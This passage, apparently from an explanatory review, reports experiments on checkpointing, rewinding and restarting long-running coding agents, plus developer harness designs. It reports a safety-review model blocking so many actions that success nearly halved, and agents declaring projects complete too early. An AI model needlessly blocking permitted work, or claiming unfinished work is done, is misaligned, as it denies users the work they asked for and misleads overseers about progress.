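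To address this, Pushkin and Abbé have the model look further ahead when the votes disagree. It plans eight moves from the current position and eight from the previous one, and the system takes a vote among the moves in those plans. With this method, GPT-5.2 solved every puzzle with n = 15, and o4-mini's success rate at n = 13 rose from 0% to 76%.

They also tried a simpler rule, in which the model makes as many moves as it can in one call and the next call continues from there. On the larger puzzles, GPT-5.2 did better with this rule than with one move per call. Pushkin and Abbé attribute this to where the calls start, since the model handled some hard positions better when it reached them after a run of correct moves than when a call began with them. A checkpoint right before a hard step can therefore be a poor place to resume, and going back a little further may help.

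### Continuing, restarting or going back

In Zhuang and colleagues' experiments, the agent itself chooses how far to go back. Their system, AgentRewind, saves a checkpoint before every model call. The agent can ask for a list of up to 80 earlier checkpoints, pick one, and write a note to itself about what went wrong.

The researchers built a benchmark called MettleBench, with 82 engineering tasks adapted from existing benchmarks. Each has between five and 12 acceptance criteria that the agent can't see. When the agent submits its work, a program tests the criteria in a fixed order and describes the first one that fails. The experiment compares four ways of responding:

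- Continue means going on with the same files and the same conversation.
- Restart means going back to the original files and an empty conversation, with a record of earlier failures.
- Safety review is the same as Continue, except that a second model can block any action it considers unsafe.
- Rewind gives the agent a choice between continuing and returning to a checkpoint.

The table gives success rates, including results on Terminal-Bench 2.0, the set of command-line tasks mentioned earlier.

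| Strategy | MettleBench, GPT-5.4 | MettleBench, GPT-5.4 mini | Terminal-Bench 2.0, GPT-5.4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Continue | 62.2% | 33.7% | 78.7% |
| Restart | 78.0% | 43.1% | 70.8% |
| Safety review | 34.1% | 36.2% | not tested |
| Rewind | 87.8% | 51.2% | 83.1% |

Rewinding came first every time, but restarting did better than continuing on MettleBench and worse on Terminal-Bench. One possible reason is that many MettleBench tasks involve operations that are hard to undo. In one task, the agent has to remove leaked passwords from a project's history and recover deleted work. Removing the passwords first can destroy the deleted work, and the agent can then get it back only by returning to an earlier state. If such damage is rarer in Terminal-Bench, restarting there would mostly discard good work. Zhuang and colleagues didn't test this explanation.

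Some of the gaps are small. On Terminal-Bench, the percentages correspond to 74 of the 89 tasks for rewinding, 70 for continuing and 63 for restarting. On MettleBench, three runs of the same task with the same strategy and model had different outcomes about a quarter of the time, so the four-task difference between rewinding and continuing is weak evidence. With GPT-5.4 mini, the advantage of rewinding over restarting is not statistically significant. With GPT-5.4, the advantage of rewinding over continuing is much clearer, and gains of 16 to 26 percentage points appeared with three different programs for running the agent.

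Rewinding helped only modestly on the third of tasks with the shortest Continue runs, and substantially more on the other two thirds. That fits the theory's prediction that checkpoints matter more for longer jobs. But a Continue run can also be long because the agent got stuck and made one repair after another, so the groups with longer runs may include tasks on which continuing works badly as well as tasks that need more steps. The runs also weren't especially long. With GPT-5.4, a Continue run averaged about 50 model and tool calls combined.

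A paired test compared rewinding with continuing from the same point of failure. The researchers took 50 failed Continue runs and made two identical copies of the files and conversation at the end of each. They told the agent in both copies to try a different approach, but let it rewind in only one. The agent recovered 30% of the runs when it could rewind and 8% when it could only continue. All 50 runs had already failed repeatedly by continuing, so the result applies to agents that are stuck. The test did not include a restart option.

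One task shows how both alternatives can fail. GPT-5.4 mini had to repair part of Astropy, an astronomy library, then build a catalogue of image files without changing six that had been deliberately damaged. The continuing agent repaired the library but ran the catalogue program with a setting that replaced the damaged files with valid ones. It tried to recreate the damaged files, but their contents didn't match the originals, and it met nine of the ten criteria.

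The restarting agent got the original files back each time and lost its finished repairs. Over 26 restarts it kept making new mistakes, such as forgetting an entry in the list of changes, and its last attempt met eight of the ten criteria. The agent with AgentRewind at first made the same mistake with the catalogue program. It then returned to the moment before it had run the program, with the library already repaired and a note about the harmful setting, and met all ten. Zhuang and colleagues picked this case as an illustration, so it doesn't show how often restarts fail this way.

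### What an agent's checkpoint must hold

A rewind restores the agent's files and context and adds the note about the failed attempt. Zhuang and colleagues removed these parts one at a time to see which ones matter, using GPT-5.4 on MettleBench.

| What a rewind restores or adds | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Files, context and a note | 87.8% |
| Files and a note, with the context left as it is | 65.9% |
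| Files and context, without a note | 51.2% |
| Context and a note, with the files left as they are | 43.9% |

Without rewinding, GPT-5.4 succeeded on 62.2% of tasks, so two of the incomplete versions did worse than having no checkpoints. If only the context goes back, the agent's record of its work no longer matches the files, which still contain the changes it meant to abandon. If the agent goes back without a note, it has no memory of the failure and may well make the same choice again. Keeping the old context is less harmful, perhaps because the agent can still read what it did, but it loses most of the benefit of rewinding.

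The note lets an agent rule out an approach that has failed, so a formula that assumes independent attempts may overestimate how many attempts the agent needs. The note can also mislead the agent if it lists the wrong step as the cause of the failure.

AgentRewind saves the files after every model call and tool call, in a store outside the agent's working folder. Going back to a saved point removes files the agent has created since then, restores deleted ones and reverses other changes. AgentRewind takes the earlier part of the conversation from the log, so the agent doesn't repeat recorded actions such as sending a message.

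AgentRewind can't undo requests to outside services or changes in programs running outside the working folder. Even inside that folder, it doesn't restore some things, such as empty folders and certain file permissions. Effects that remain after a rewind can make a failure fatal, in the sense used in the earlier budget calculation, no matter how many checkpoints there are.

Safety review is meant to prevent such damage by checking actions before they happen. In this experiment it cut GPT-5.4's success rate almost in half. The reviewing model was small, and a better reviewer might block less useful work, so the result is weak evidence about whether prevention can work in general.

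### Unequal numbers of attempts

MettleBench runs had no limit on time, steps or tokens. A run ended when the agent succeeded or when five submissions in a row failed on the same criterion. Failing on a different criterion resets the count, so some strategies can get many more attempts than others. This is how the restarting agent could make 26 attempts at the Astropy task. The success rates therefore compare strategies under the same stopping rule, but not with the same amount of time, steps or tokens.

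AgentRewind logs token use for every model call, but Zhuang and colleagues report no totals in the main results or the appendix, so readers can't compare how many tokens each strategy used. They do plot success against the number of events. Continuing levels off first, while rewinding keeps improving after the other strategies have stopped. That suggests the extra events are useful, but some events use many more tokens than others, because a call late in a long conversation makes the model process far more text than the first call after a restart.

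The strategies also differ in more than the point they return to. The restarting agent has to start over after its first rejected submission, even if it could fix the problem in a minute. Its record of past failures comes from the checking program, while the rewinding agent writes its own notes. The rewinding agent can also restart by choosing the first checkpoint. Its advantage could come from keeping finished work, from better notes or from choosing when to go back, and the comparison can't show how much each contributes.

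The experiment therefore supports restoring files and context together when an agent is stuck and something outside it can detect the failure. It doesn't measure how total completion time grows with task length. Measuring that would require running the same kind of task at several lengths, giving each strategy an equal budget, and counting all tokens used, including those in failed attempts.

### How developers resume long runs

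Developers face a related problem even when nothing fails. A model can read only a limited amount of text at once, its *context window*, and a project that takes days produces more than that, so the agent has to work in sessions. Anthropic's *Effective harnesses for long-running agents* (2025) compares this to a software project whose engineers work in shifts, each arriving with no memory of the shift before. The article describes steady progress across many sessions as an unsolved problem.

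ZenML's *Long-Running Agent Harness for Multi-Context Software Development* (2025) summarizes Anthropic's solution for agents that left features unfinished, repeated work or declared a project complete too early. A first agent sets up a list of features, a repository that keeps earlier versions of the code, and a progress file. Later agents add to the project bit by bit, test it in a web browser and leave the code in a clean state for the next session. A new session therefore has the files and some notes, but not the old conversation.

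AgentRewind restores the conversation up to the checkpoint, so the two designs differ in how much context they keep. One reason to drop context is that performance declines as the context fills, which Anthropic also warns about in its instructions for the programming agent Claude Code. Another is that rereading a long history costs money.

Zhao and colleagues measured this on chains of 16 mathematics problems, in which each problem depends on earlier answers. When GPT-6 Astra received the full history at every step, it read about 35,100 tokens per chain and got the final answer right in 67 of 70 chains. When it received only the values it needed, and a second call checked each answer, it read about 3,200 tokens and got all 70 right. When it solved the whole chain in a single call, it used about 1,300 tokens and got 65 right. The differences in accuracy could be due to chance, and either the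 checks or the shorter context could explain them. The saving in text is much larger, though it shrinks when the model reuses text it has already processed. In tests on a separate set of chains, such reuse cut the ratio between the first two methods from 11 to about three.

Whether a fresh context helps also depends on the model. Anthropic's *Scaling Managed Agents* reports that Claude Sonnet 4.5 tended to finish tasks too early as it approached the limit of its context window, so the developers cleared the context partway through long runs. They reconsidered this when they moved to Claude Opus 4.5, and cite it as an example of a design choice that can go out of date.

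Checks have become a larger part of these systems. In a later account of building complete applications, Anthropic says its earlier methods improved results only up to a point. In the newer design, according to InfoQ (2026), separate agents plan, carry out and evaluate the work, and people still calibrate the evaluation at the start. These are companies' reports about their own products, so they are better evidence of what developers do than of how much it helps.

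Osmani writes in *Long-running Agents*, an overview of systems at Google and Anthropic, that anyone can build a working version of the basic mechanism in an evening with a short script and a file that lists the tasks. According to Osmani, most of what the two companies have added makes such runs recoverable, secure and easy to monitor at scale.
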